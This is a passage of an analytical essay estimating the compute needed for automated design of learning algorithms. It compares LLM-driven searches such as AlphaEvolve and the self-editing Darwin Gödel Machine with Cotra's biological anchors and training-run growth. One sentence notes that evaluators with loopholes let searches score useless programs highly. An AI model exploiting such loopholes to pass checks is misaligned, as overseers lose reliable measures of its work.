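Generating a picture probably takes at least a thousand times as much compute as a step in XLand. Even so, for a learner as large as a human brain, the environment would take less compute than the learner. One such chip running for a 32-year lifetime would do 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of Cotra's central estimate for the brain itself. An XLand-like world would add less than a ten-thousandth of that estimate. The compute for running environments therefore looks manageable unless each learner needs a world far more detailed than Genie's.

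Writing the environments takes even less compute. Suppose a language model uses 10^11 parameters for each *token*, or piece of a word, at two operations per parameter. A program of 5,000 tokens then takes 10^15 FLOP. If the model writes 100 drafts for every one it keeps, a million finished environments take 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in one human lifetime of learning.

Choosing among the drafts could take much more compute. If a filter like XLand's gave a brain-sized learner 20 one-day trials in each of 100 drafts, it would use about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or a sixth of a lifetime's compute, for each environment kept. But a day may be too short to show whether an environment teaches anything important. If every draft needed Clune's full comparison, which takes one lifetime for an experienced learner and one for an untrained learner, each environment kept would take 200 lifetimes of compute.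 A million of them would take 2 × 10^32 FLOP, over a thousand times as much as with the short filter and within a factor of about 15 of Cotra's genome anchor.

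## Language models as designers of algorithms

A language model that can write code for an environment can also write code for a learning algorithm. Several groups have therefore used language models in the outer loop to propose changes to the algorithm, in place of random edits. A random edit takes almost no compute to make but usually breaks the program, while a model's edits usually run and often have a sensible purpose.

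The cost formula then becomes:

C = N × (P + R × (L + E))

P is the compute the model uses to write one proposal. If it reads and writes 50,000 tokens at 2 × 10^11 FLOP each, the rate assumed earlier for writing environments, P is 10^16 FLOP. That can be more than it takes to train a very small network, so proposals add significantly to the total when tests need little compute. But it is only a hundred-millionth of the compute in a human lifetime of learning. If each candidate needs a lifetime-sized test, P hardly matters, and the total compute depends on how many tests the proposals save.

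If one in a million random edits contains the needed improvement, and one in a thousand model proposals does, using the model reduces N by a factor of about a thousand. This advantage comes from *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and code that people wrote. The formula leaves out the compute for pretraining because that stage is already complete.

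### One cycle of the search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is a good example of how these searches work. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an *evaluator*, a function that runs a program and returns its scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
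2. It gives these programs and their scores to a language model, which replies with passages of old code and their replacements.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program. If the program is a learning algorithm, this means training a learner with it. Weak candidates fail a small test first and never reach the expensive ones.
4. The system stores the new program with its scores, and the cycle starts again.

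*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the model supplying variation and the evaluator determining fitness. The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, because a low-scoring program may contain an idea that helps later.

### AlphaEvolve's searches

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions. FunSearch also used a language model, though a small one, and changed only single functions of at most 20 lines. The thousandfold reduction therefore came from better models and fuller prompts, and it doesn't measure how a language model compares with random edits. Both figures also describe typical use and don't come from a controlled comparison.

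With so few candidates, each test can be long. Novikov and colleagues say that about 100 compute-hours per candidate is feasible. Five thousand such tests would take 500,000 compute-hours, about as many as Zoph and Le's architecture search used in 2016. On chips doing 10^14 useful FLOP/s, the 5,000 tests would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Many of AlphaEvolve's searches probably used far less compute, since a computer can check most mathematical constructions quickly.

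AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. The search reached this result through 15 successive changes to a simple starting program. When the researchers turned off the evolutionary search, so that the model always worked from the same initial program, the results were clearly worse, which shows that the search contributed something the model could not supply by itself.

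At Google, AlphaEvolve sped up a program that multiplies matrices on the company's chips by 23% on average, which shortened the training of the Gemini language models by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Shortening a training run the size of GPT-4's (2 × 10^25 FLOP) by 1% would free enough chip time for 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so even the large search above could recover the compute it used in one such run. These results increase the compute available but don't reduce the compute required, because Gemini still does the same multiplications and learns by the rule that people gave it.

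*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked over many months to find the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator with a loophole gives high scores to useless programs, and the experts often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the results. An estimate of the compute used in the search should include their failed attempts, although the figure of "thousands of proposals" may not.

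Some outside evidence suggests that the method doesn't depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the program that makes the proposals stays fixed, but the Darwin Gödel Machine changes that program too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), with Clune as one of two senior authors, started with a simple *coding agent*, a language model connected to tools for running commands and editing files. The agent edits its own code to become a better programmer, which should also make it better at editing its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers used tests instead.

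Every new agent that can still edit code goes into an archive. The program chooses parents at random, in proportion to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score as a fraction of 1, and n is the number of working children it has. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the program is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. In one run on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems in open-source software, the best agent descended from two agents that scored worse than their own parents.

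The run produced 80 new agents in about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly to run language models. Each agent first tried 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code tried 50 more. Only the best tried a further 140. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing all 80 that way would have cost about $28,000, more than the whole run. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, $22,000 buys about 7 billion tokens, or 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP at the rate used above.

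The agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The best openly available human-designed agent scored 51% on the same 200 tasks with a version of the same model. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, so selecting the highest scorer exaggerated the gain on those tasks. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

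In one control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off. In another, the program kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change made later progress harder. Each control run cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full version, so the full version's better results may be partly due to its extra compute.

These gains came from changing how an agent uses a finished model, while the model's weights, architecture and learning algorithm stayed the same. The winning agents, for example, had a more precise editing tool and tried a task several times before choosing an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program, but they left this out because training such models takes so much compute. If each of the 80 candidates had required a training run as large as GPT-4's, the total would have been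 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about a million times the compute they used.

They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agent's control. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Both changes could help the search make better use of its tests, but neither reduces the compute needed for a test that involves training a large model.

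### A search for update rules

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) did train a new learner for each candidate in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. They searched for code that computes the quantity a learner reduces by gradient descent. They kept everything else fixed, including a small network with two layers of 256 units and the Adam optimizer. In 65% of cases the language model rewrote one component of an existing candidate, and otherwise it combined two candidates.

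Each candidate rule went through 25 training runs, with five random starts on each of five control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. A search lasted ten generations with at least 24 new rules in each, or at least 240 rules and 6,000 training runs in total. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a full search took about twelve and a half days. If the GPUs reached 30% of an assumed peak of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a full search used 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. On that estimate, testing a rule took up to 10^17 FLOP, about ten times as much as writing it.

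The results depended heavily on which language model proposed the rules. The researchers ran two searches with GPT-5.2 and two with Claude 4.5 Opus. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69, and those from Claude scored 0.37 to 0.47. The researchers dropped Claude's rules as uncompetitive, so half of the search compute produced nothing they used. Keeping the candidates varied also helped. The final rules did better when the program chose the second parent for a combination by both its score and its difference from the first parent than when it used only one of these.

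The researchers tested the best rule from each of the two GPT-5.2 searches on ten tasks, including the original five. The better of the two rules on each task beat the best of four hand-designed algorithms on three tasks, tied with it on two and lost to it on five. On a simulated swimmer, the evolved rule scored 248, while the best hand-designed algorithm, PPO, scored 95. On a two-legged walker, the evolved rule scored 1,604, while SAC, another hand-designed algorithm, scored 4,595. These results use the best score reached during each training run, and learners trained with the evolved rules often got worse afterwards.

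The search also tested for novelty, because the researchers forbade several standard mechanisms, including DQN's method of building each target from its own estimate of later rewards. Both winning rules instead learn to predict how the environment will respond and then plan a few steps ahead. Planning with a learned model is also an old idea, and Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine existing mechanisms and are not fundamentally new. Goldie and colleagues similarly found that the best weight-update rule from their language model closely resembled Adam.

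DiscoRL used about 300 times as much compute as one of these searches, but it learned its predictions without a language model. It also produced a more convincing rule, although the two projects tested their rules on different tasks. If general intelligence needs a learning algorithm unlike any that people have described, a language model might never propose it, in which case testing fewer candidates would not save compute.

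### Whole research projects

Some systems also choose the research question. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes a paper. Its developers estimated that the first version, in 2024, cost about $15 per paper. They submitted three papers from a later version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, but none met the standard of the main conference. Sakana AI, the company that led the project, calls the successful paper the first fully AI-generated paper to pass rigorous human peer review.

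Peer review is a poor evaluator for a search. Reviewers have too little time and often disagree, so a system that submits many papers will get some accepted by luck. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore gave agents the central question of a strong unpublished paper and asked its authors to grade the agents' work.

They did this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors, who graded the results, rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but this is better evidence about research ability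 than one accepted workshop paper because the graders knew the subject unusually well.

Under the cost formula, agents that engineer well but lack good ideas bring a limited gain, because they reduce the human work in each experiment but still need many experiments before a success. In the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune, who now works there, hopes for communities of AI agents that build on one another's discoveries. Such communities would be an outer loop over research itself, but they would still need a way to tell which discoveries are worth building on.

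### What laboratories report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

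Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude does that part instantly, the other 74% takes as long as before, so research becomes at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do at least half the work instantly. Even then, experiments would have to wait for computers to train the models.

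The companies' measures also cover far more than the search for learning algorithms. An agent that fixes a data-processing program for a human-led project helps people design algorithms faster, but it doesn't automate the design.

### Whether this is the automated route

In the automated route, an outer loop designs the learner. The search for update rules designed one part of the learner this way. A language model proposed the rules, and the program selected the winners by score. But people had designed the language model and trained it on human text.

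The information supplied by selection gives a rough idea of how much the outer loop contributed. Choosing one rule out of 24 in each of ten generations supplies about 46 bits, less than half the information needed to specify AmoebaNet's two cells. The model also received summaries of earlier training runs, which added some information. Most of the rest of the code must have come from what the model had learned about programs that people wrote, so by this measure the search was largely a way of choosing among human ideas.

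Clune, who expected hybrids, would not exclude a system because it starts with a pretrained language model. He wrote that an AI-GA would not begin with "a soup of atoms", and he would allow it internet data, including textbook problems and existing machine learning benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper presents self-improving systems as a continuation of the same programme. However, a pretrained model can supply many known ways to build a learner, which replaces much more of the outer loop's work than giving the learner textbook problems to learn from.

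We think "hybrid" is the right name, and that it is most useful to say which of Clune's three parts each project automates: the architecture, the learning algorithm or the training environments. In AlphaEvolve's work at Google and the Darwin Gödel Machine, all three were left to people. The search for update rules automated part of the learning algorithm, and OMNI-EPIC automated the environments. None of these projects automated all three, so none is a small working version of a complete AI-GA.

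If today's language models could find a generally intelligent learner, given enough tests, a hybrid might arrive before any system that people design directly. But perhaps only a model that is already generally intelligent could propose the right designs, in which case people would have designed a generally intelligent system by hand before the search began.

### Whether the search pays for pretraining

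Suppose pretraining the proposer took 10^26 FLOP, five times as much as GPT-4's training. The table adds this to the compute for the search for update rules and for three hypothetical searches with learners that need as much compute as a human lifetime. Each proposal takes 10^16 FLOP, as before.

| Search | FLOP for tests | FLOP for proposals | Total with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 update rules on small tasks | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^18 | 10^26 |
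| 80 learners, one lifetime each | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 learners, one lifetime each | 10^27 | 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 1,000 learners, 1,000 lifetimes each | 10^30 | 10^19 | 10^30 |

Including pretraining multiplies the compute for the search for update rules by about four million. It adds only 10% to a search over a thousand lifetimes, and practically nothing if learners are as inefficient as Cotra assumed. Whether to include pretraining therefore matters a great deal for judging today's small searches, but much less for estimating how much compute general intelligence would need.

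A laboratory that already has a suitable model can leave pretraining out of its compute estimate, because that compute has been used whether or not the laboratory runs the search. An estimate of all the compute the automated route needs from the beginning should include pretraining. If the model also serves many other purposes, it is fairer to count a share of pretraining in proportion to use, and this share would be tiny for a single search.

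On a stricter view, an AI-GA may not use human designs at all, which rules out the language model. The search would then again take the million lifetimes in the earlier example, or 10^30 FLOP. If it also needs as many trials as Cotra's genome anchor assumes, it takes 3 × 10^33 FLOP. One could instead keep the language model and count the human thinking behind its training text. About 10^11 people have ever lived, so at 10^24 FLOP each, their brains did at most about 10^35 FLOP. Only a small part of that ended up in writing about algorithms, but the model still benefits from a large amount of search that people had already done.

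The reduction from a million candidates to a thousand is still an assumption. None of the searches above compared a language model with random edits on learners close to this size. The best evidence for the reduction comes from problems with quick, exact tests, such as multiplying matrices, whereas a test of general learning would be slow and noisy. Sygkounas and colleagues needed 25 training runs per rule even on simple control tasks. A thousand candidates with 25 lifetimes each would take 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

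Fewer rounds would also weaken Byrnes's objection that an outer loop would take decades. Ten generations of month-long training runs would take less than a year. At the same pace, producing the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 agents two at a time would take more than three years, and a longer search might be out of date before it finished.

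## Compute and pace of hand-designed methods

An automated search has to be compared with hand-designed methods that people keep improving while it runs. There are two ways to estimate how much compute the hand-designed route needs. One starts from the size of the human brain, and the other from the rate at which language models improve with training.

### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra gave a combined 25% of her probability to the human-lifetime, genome and evolution anchors. According to Epoch AI's summary, she gave 65% to three *neural-network anchors*, which assume that researchers keep building networks like those of 2020, make one roughly as powerful as a brain, and train it in the usual way.

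Cotra calculates the training compute by multiplying the same quantities as for the genome anchor: 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, the effective horizon (the length of experience in one example) and the number of examples, which depends on how many parameters the network has.

To estimate the number of parameters, she looked at existing networks, which do 1 to 100 operations per parameter per output. A system working at human speed would produce 0.1 to 10 outputs per second, since people read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. She settled on roughly 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

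A smaller worked example in her report shows how data grows with size:

number of examples = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

A network ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as many examples. Each example takes ten times as much compute, so total compute rises about 63-fold. At 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or about two per parameter.

The horizon accounts for all the differences between the three anchors:

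| Anchor | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 15% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 | 20% |

Multiplying the central values gives somewhat more than these medians, for example 2 × 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon, probably because Cotra combined whole probability distributions. Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 for the short anchor and 10^37 for the long one. Astral Codex Ten's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* simplifies the calculation to 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon, which falls between the two versions. These differences are small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long anchors.

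### Which horizon applies

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A program that answers customer service calls might need only a short horizon. A call lasts several minutes, but the program mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and each word of a transcript gives it feedback on that. She thought short-horizon training could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do.

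The argument for long horizons comes from evolution. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over many generations that each lasted months or years, so it might take that much experience to tell which of two learners learns better.

Most training would mix the two, and a small share of long examples can account for most of the compute. If 1% of examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average is about 3.7 days. Cotra also considered a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knows the right share, and the compute differs by a factor of about 150,000 between these two values.

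Training on short examples can be enough if the skills carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's program for the strategy game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20. Its fast tactics made up for mediocre long-term strategy. Cotra also suggested that a system could learn short steps of reasoning, chain them together, and then train on the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games similarly, by searching many moves ahead and training its network to predict the search's choices.

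The long-horizon anchor is also only partly hand-designed. One version Cotra describes puts a population of agents in rich simulated worlds, where they compete and cooperate for years of their own time. People would choose the architecture and the outer training rule, but the agents would have to develop their own way of learning. This is close to Clune's automated route, so the anchor's 10^38 FLOP is a poor estimate of the compute people would need if they could design an efficient learning algorithm themselves.

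### Imitating a scientist

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, propose a method that doesn't depend on the brain. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls it the *direct approach*. They ask how much training a language model needs before an expert can't tell its scientific writing from a scientist's. They assume that a model that passes this test is at least as competent as the scientist.

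In their chess example, a grandmaster has to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program from a human grandmaster. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster. But a program can also play well without playing like a human, as a Go program does when it beats everyone in a recognisably inhuman way. The method gives an upper bound because a useful system need not imitate people.

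A *scaling law* connects this test to compute. It is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training text. The direct approach uses the one that DeepMind published in 2022 with a model named Chinchilla. With the central values that Epoch AI assigns, it is:

loss = floor + 306 / parameters^0.34 + 411 / tokens^0.28

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor that no model can get below. The loss above that floor equals the average evidence each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

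A perfect judge needs about 1.8 units of evidence, on average, to become 90% sure. If each token provides 0.0044 units, the judge must read about 400 tokens. Epoch AI's staff guessed that a human expert would need about 53 times as much text, or 21,000 tokens, which is nearly four average-length scientific papers. Under the scaling law, reaching a loss that close to the minimum takes about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

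Epoch AI treats this kind of result as a soft upper bound and lowers it by multiplying its distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. This brings the central case down to about 10^32 FLOP. The size of the reduction is a judgement about how much easier competence is than imitation.

The main objection is that the answer depends on the length of text required and the human judge's disadvantage, neither of which anyone has measured. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, varied both and found that reasonable changes led to very different forecasts. This is because, under the scaling law, fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length, 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, is enough to spread the upper bound from 10^28 to 2 × 10^41 FLOP.

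The exponents matter almost as much. Epoch AI gives each a standard deviation of 0.05, and raising both by that amount lowers the central bound from 5 × 10^34 to 8 × 10^29 FLOP. In 2024 Epoch AI researchers tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and found inconsistencies in the published results. Even a good fit would have to hold for many orders of magnitude beyond the training runs it was based on.

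Barnett and Besiroglu suggest an experiment to measure the human disadvantage. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. The results would narrow the range, but they wouldn't show that convincing writing implies scientific ability. A paper can describe experiments that never took place, and a judge who sees only the text might not notice.

### The largest training runs

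The largest training run with a published estimate used much less compute than either method requires. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok-3, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025.

Most of these figures are estimates, because companies rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It based its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 on comparisons with other models, and labels that estimate "speculative".

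As of July 2026, Epoch AI had not published a higher estimate for any closed model released that year, probably because of secrecy rather than an end to growth. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

More compute in a single training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had found through experiments.

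### The outer loop inside a laboratory

Those experiments are also an outer loop, in which researchers train many small models with different architectures, data and learning rules, compare the results, and use the best combination in a large run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a company wants to be sure its algorithm is right before starting a long, expensive run.

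Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development, including training, and about half to run its products for customers. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development. Most of that was for experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories.

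OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the average was about 900,000. At 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, that many chips could do 8.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, including about 4 × 10^27 for research and development. If at least half of the research and development compute again went to experiments, the experiments used more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or four times as much as Grok 4's training run.

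The true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower, because small experiments often leave chips partly idle. Some of the experiments were also for other products, such as video generators. Even so, people at one company apparently used about 250,000 times as much compute on experiments in a year as DiscoRL used for its whole search.

Comparing an automated search with one final training run is therefore unfair. A search over 1,000 learners, each with a human lifetime of compute, would take 10^27 FLOP. That is twice Grok 4's final run, but less than half of the compute OpenAI probably used for experiments in 2025. The search total includes all the failed candidates, while the Grok 4 figure leaves out the compute used to choose its design.

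A fairer comparison is between the total compute for the search and the compute for a hand-designed system's experiments and final training run combined. Another is between the compute for training the finished learner and the compute for the final run alone. Cotra's neural-network anchors estimate only the final run. She assumed that researchers would first spend about two to five years designing the system, and their experiments during those years would require additional compute.

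Counting the researchers' own thinking would change the total little. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 1,000 people working 2,000 hours each do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. Leaving out past research matters more, because a laboratory can start from decades of published results without repeating the experiments behind them, although an automated search can start from the same results if its designers allow it.

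### How fast people improve algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If a task took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10^23 now, algorithms have become four times as efficient.

One way to measure how fast algorithms improve is to train old and new models to the same score. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in 2020. The best design of 2019 matched AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 44 times fewer FLOP. Another way is to fit a statistical model to published results from many systems, and separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute and data. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for the ImageNet test in 2022. According to Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, they found that the compute needed to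 reach a given performance halved about every nine months.

| Measurement | Time for required compute to halve | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image classifiers | 9 months | 2.5 times (80% interval 1.8 to 6) |
| Epoch AI's figure for leading AI systems, as Astral Codex Ten reports it | 7 to 8 months | 3 times |

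Cotra had assumed progress of only about 1.3 times a year. She lowered Hernandez and Brown's result because she expected faster progress on a narrow, well-defined test than towards a general system. Astral Codex Ten considers this her most important error. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet's performance had become an easy one. Most of the large savings on that task had already been made, while leading systems still had much to gain.

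Cotra's reason for caution still partly holds. Some changes that count as progress on ImageNet help with no other task. A fixed target also measures how little compute people need to reproduce an old ability, not how soon they will reach a new one.

The measured improvement also depends on model size, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. Suppose an old method's error falls in proportion to compute^-0.10 and a new method's in proportion to compute^-0.11, and both have the same error at 10^18 FLOP. The new method matches an old run of 10^22 FLOP with 2.3 times less compute, and an old run of 10^26 FLOP with 5.3 times less. A researcher who compared only the smaller runs would report less than half the saving found at the larger size. Part of the yearly improvement may therefore come from using larger models, and would shrink if training runs stopped growing.

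*A compute-based framework* describes three possible sources of progress: ideas that work immediately, ideas that become useful only at large scale, and ideas found by testing many alternatives, which takes compute. Algorithms for chess, scheduling problems and logic puzzles have improved at rates similar to those of the hardware they ran on. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that faster hardware allowed researchers to find and use good ideas, since the similar rates would otherwise be an odd coincidence. If it is right, hand-designed methods also benefit from growing compute, which weakens one of Clune's main reasons for expecting the automated route to win.

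The next table shows how far Grok 4's run falls short of each estimate. The last column assumes that algorithms improved threefold a year, from 2020 to 2025 for Cotra's anchors and from 2023 to 2025 for the direct approach.

| Estimate | FLOP required | Multiple of Grok 4's run | Multiple after algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20,000 | 80 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 6 × 10^7 | 250,000 |
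| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^8 |
| Direct approach, upper bound | 5 × 10^34 | 10^8 | 10^7 |
| Direct approach, after Epoch AI's reduction | 10^32 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

The threefold rate is less certain for the medium and long horizons because researchers have mostly measured progress on tasks with quick feedback. A better method for predicting the next word, for example, may not help an agent learn from year-long trials.

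### What the systems can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review reports that AI systems can do most tasks that take a person seconds, can do a growing share of tasks that take hours, and are close to doing tasks that take a day. Progress sped up around 2024, when developers found ways for models to use more computation while answering. Training compute doesn't include that computation, so it accounts for less of a system's ability than it did in 2020.

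The review concludes that the shortest of Cotra's horizons is "ruled out", because systems can already do tasks that take seconds but are not yet generally intelligent. But METR measures the length of a task, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed for feedback during training. A model can learn from feedback on each word and still use what it learned in a task that lasts hours. Today's systems got most of their general knowledge from feedback on each word, so their progress on longer tasks is some evidence for short horizons. It isn't conclusive, because developers now also use rewards to train models on longer tasks.

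The systems already help researchers by writing code and running experiments. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. That measures how much the researchers use the agents, not what they discover with them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but made little progress on open research questions.

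Hand-designed systems had therefore not reached general intelligence by late 2026, but they had come much further than Cotra's medium and long anchors would suggest for runs of this size. Cotra thought a system might need those longer horizons to learn a complex new skill over months as efficiently as a person does. Tasks that last a few hours or a day are a poor test of that ability, because a system can complete them mainly with what it already knows.

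## When enough compute would exist, and whether hand-designed methods succeed first

A compute requirement becomes a date once we know how much compute a project can use today and how fast that amount grows. Counting in orders of magnitude:

years until feasible = (orders required − savings − orders available now) ÷ orders gained per year

Cotra's evolution estimate is 10^41 FLOP. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 14.3 orders of magnitude less. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that rate, and with no reduction in the compute needed, closing the gap would take about 20 years (14.3 ÷ 0.7). Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run of 10^41 FLOP would become possible in late 2045.

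If engineers can save 10 orders of magnitude, the middle of the three figures that Shulman and Bostrom considered, 4.3 orders remain and the wait falls to about six years. If they can save 25 orders, the compute already exists, because even Shulman and Bostrom's highest total, 3 × 10^51 FLOP, would fall to 3 × 10^26, slightly less than Grok 4 used.

| Growth in available compute | Years with no savings | Years with 5 orders saved | Years with 10 orders saved |
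|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times a year | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 times a year | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 times a year | 24 | 15 | 7 |
| 2.6 times a year | 34 | 22 | 10 |
| 1.3 times a year | 119 | 77 | 36 |

The first three rows cover Epoch AI's 90% interval for recent growth. Within that interval, the growth rate changes the wait by a few years, while a saving of 10 orders of magnitude shortens it by 70%. The last row assumes that spending stops growing and that compute grows only because chip prices halve every two and a half years, the rate Cotra assumed. At that slower rate, each order of magnitude saved shortens the wait by about eight years instead of 1.4. Measuring the savings is therefore a better first step toward a more accurate date than refining the growth rate.

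Evolution may have been lucky on Earth, and correcting for that would raise the compute estimate by zero to six orders of magnitude. If available compute grows fivefold a year, this would delay the date when enough exists by up to nine years.

### How long fivefold growth can last

Training compute has grown because machines have become faster and training runs have become longer. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site in Abilene, Texas, planned to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026. The Abilene system is about 160 times faster, which is equivalent to growth of 3.55 times a year. Runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Together, these two rates imply that training compute grows almost fivefold each year.

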